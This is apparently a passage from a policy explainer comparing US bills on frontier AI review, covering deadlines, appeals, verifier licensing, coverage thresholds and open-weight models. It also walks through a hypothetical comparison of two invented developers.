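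Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes separating the two jobs, though government agencies would still make the final decision. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, which would make political favouritism easier to spot. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable.

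With a single standard, one mistake could also affect every model. If an official test overstated the difficulty of real attacks, every developer might release a dangerous model with the government's approval. An external threshold should therefore be a minimum, so that a developer can still hold back a model that passes, as Anthropic might have done in the spring. The SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would also let states keep stronger protections.

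The FRONTIER Act would make a shared mistake less likely by licensing verifiers that each propose their own methods, but developers could then look for the most lenient verifier. To discourage leniency, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of losing a licence would help only if somebody discovered the failure, which might take a serious attack.

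### Deadlines and late reviewers

A review can delay access for defenders as well as attackers. If the American AI Security Act had been in force in spring 2026, and the NSA had received each model on the day its developer announced it, a 30-day review would have ended on 7 May for Mythos Preview and 23 May for GPT-5.5. With the extension, the dates would have been 6 June and 22 June.

If giving partners access counted as a release, the partners in Project Glasswing would have lost weeks they could have spent fixing flaws. Anthropic could have submitted the model earlier, since its staff had used a version of it from February. Lawmakers could also let vetted defenders use a model during its review, but they would then need fair rules for choosing them, like the published criteria the Federation wants.

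The rule for a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may release the model if the government is late. This stops an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a product by doing nothing. But reviews are most likely to run late for the models that are hardest to assess, so the most worrying models could reach the public before their reviews are finished.

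Lawmakers could reduce that risk by allowing only a limited release at the deadline. The developer could sell to verified users while the reviewer finished, and to everyone after a final date unless officials obtained a separate order. Limited release is one of five outcomes De Mooy would allow a review to have, along with full release, release with conditions, a short delay to gather more evidence, and a restriction under a named legal power. She wants written reasons for each decision, based on published standards.

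### Appeals and political favour

In June 2026, the government's export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for 19 days. There were no published criteria for restoring them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would prevent much of that uncertainty. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days or, after making a written finding, a final order lasting 90 days. Each order would have to state its reasons, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. Renewing a final order would require a new finding.

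The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. No federal official could use another legal power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still try to avoid these rules by giving a different reason for an export control, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

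Anthropic's draft would protect developers more, because a judge would have to agree before the government could suspend a model. This requirement makes political favouritism harder, but it could delay a suspension in an emergency. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers appeal if they think officials have been too strict, but it gives no equivalent hearing to, for example, a hospital that thinks they have been too lenient. Public records could partly make up for this. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. If one company's models always passed in a week while another's took two months, Congress could ask why.

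### Keeping up with new models

Models are improving so quickly at hacking that a law naming a particular test or score would soon be out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't name a test, officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and could revoke a verifier's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

Even a yearly review may be too slow, since by spring 2026 Mythos Preview was already too capable for AISI's longest tasks to measure. A regulator could replace a test as soon as any model reached the test's maximum, without waiting for the next review.

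The FRONTIER Act is less flexible about which models and companies it covers. An official would review the limits on computing power, revenue and spending every two years, but could only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the compute limit ought to fall, but only Congress could lower it. The bill's sponsors may have wanted to stop officials from gradually extending the law to small companies. But the law could therefore miss a small company's dangerous model.

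### Foreign and open-weight models

The July FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A cheaper model with the same hacking ability could fall outside that requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because it covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If each new model counted as a separate system, the act would not cover it in its first year on sale. A company that gave its model away might never reach $500 million.

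The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment, which is sensible because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The act covers models used in American commerce, including foreign ones, but American officials can't stop a criminal from downloading a model that a foreign company has published. Gottheimer's CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but criminals could still use those models against a hospital.

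An external threshold would therefore mostly gain time. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as AISI has estimated, a rule for closed models could gain roughly that much. It would be most useful if people spent those months repairing software. After that, the regulator should check whether restricting the closed models still protects anyone, because by then the restrictions may mainly inconvenience defenders.

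### Two models with the same score

Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented developers from earlier, each have a model that matches the spring 2026 results, succeeding on about 70% of AISI's expert tasks and completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Even with safeguards, Alder's model adds $400 million a year in harm, while Birch's adds $40 million. That harm comes from separate break-ins that cost about $1 million each, so Alder's model adds roughly 400 break-ins a year and Birch's adds 40.

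None of those break-ins causes close to $1 billion in damage, so the catastrophic-risk rules in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would not cover them. Both sets of rules would treat the two companies alike, even though Alder's model does ten times as much damage as the other company's.

Now suppose that each year there is also a 10% chance of one $2 billion attack with Alder's safeguards and a 1% chance with Birch's. The expected loss from that attack is $200 million for Alder's model and $20 million for Birch's. If each model brings $100 million in benefits, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act should find Birch's safeguards adequate and Alder's inadequate.

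| Proposal | Would both models face the same process? | Could the outcomes differ because of safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, if both are covered | Yes, if the NSA recommends stronger safeguards for Alder only |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, if both companies are large enough | Yes, because safeguards are part of the test |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Only if a judge found one of the risks imminent |
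| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Not before an incident |
| National AI Charter Act | Yes | Yes, if the government tests the safeguards too |

The SAFE AI Act would also make both companies write safety frameworks, but its sponsors' announcement doesn't say how good the companies' safeguards would have to be.

Alder's inadequate safeguards wouldn't necessarily keep its model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could prescribe improvements, but the Secretary could suspend the model only if the risk was imminent. A 10% chance over a year might not count as imminent. Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent risk, so a judge might refuse to stop either model. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could make stronger safeguards a condition of Alder's release if it finished on time.

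The real decisions in April were harder to compare, because Anthropic gave a model without automatic blocking to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI sold a model with safeguards to the public. The FRONTIER Act would have counted both as deployments. It excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that would not have covered Anthropic's partners, who were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. So both companies would have had to publish a report on capabilities and risks at release.

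A verifier could then have approved both releases, because a common threshold would not require every developer to reduce harm in the same way. One could restrict users and another could filter requests. The two companies could still have disagreed about which defenders should get access first, but the verifier would have checked whether each model's protections were good enough.

### What could become law?

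Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Senator Maria Cantwell could then chair the Senate Commerce Committee. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says she has proposed NIST safety standards and independent audits before release.

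President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but calls overriding a veto "pretty hard". An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau and colleagues count at least 56 Democratic senators and 259 Democratic representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters could need up to 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

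Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might attract majorities that large. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Congress could adopt all of these measures without deciding how much hacking ability should delay a release.
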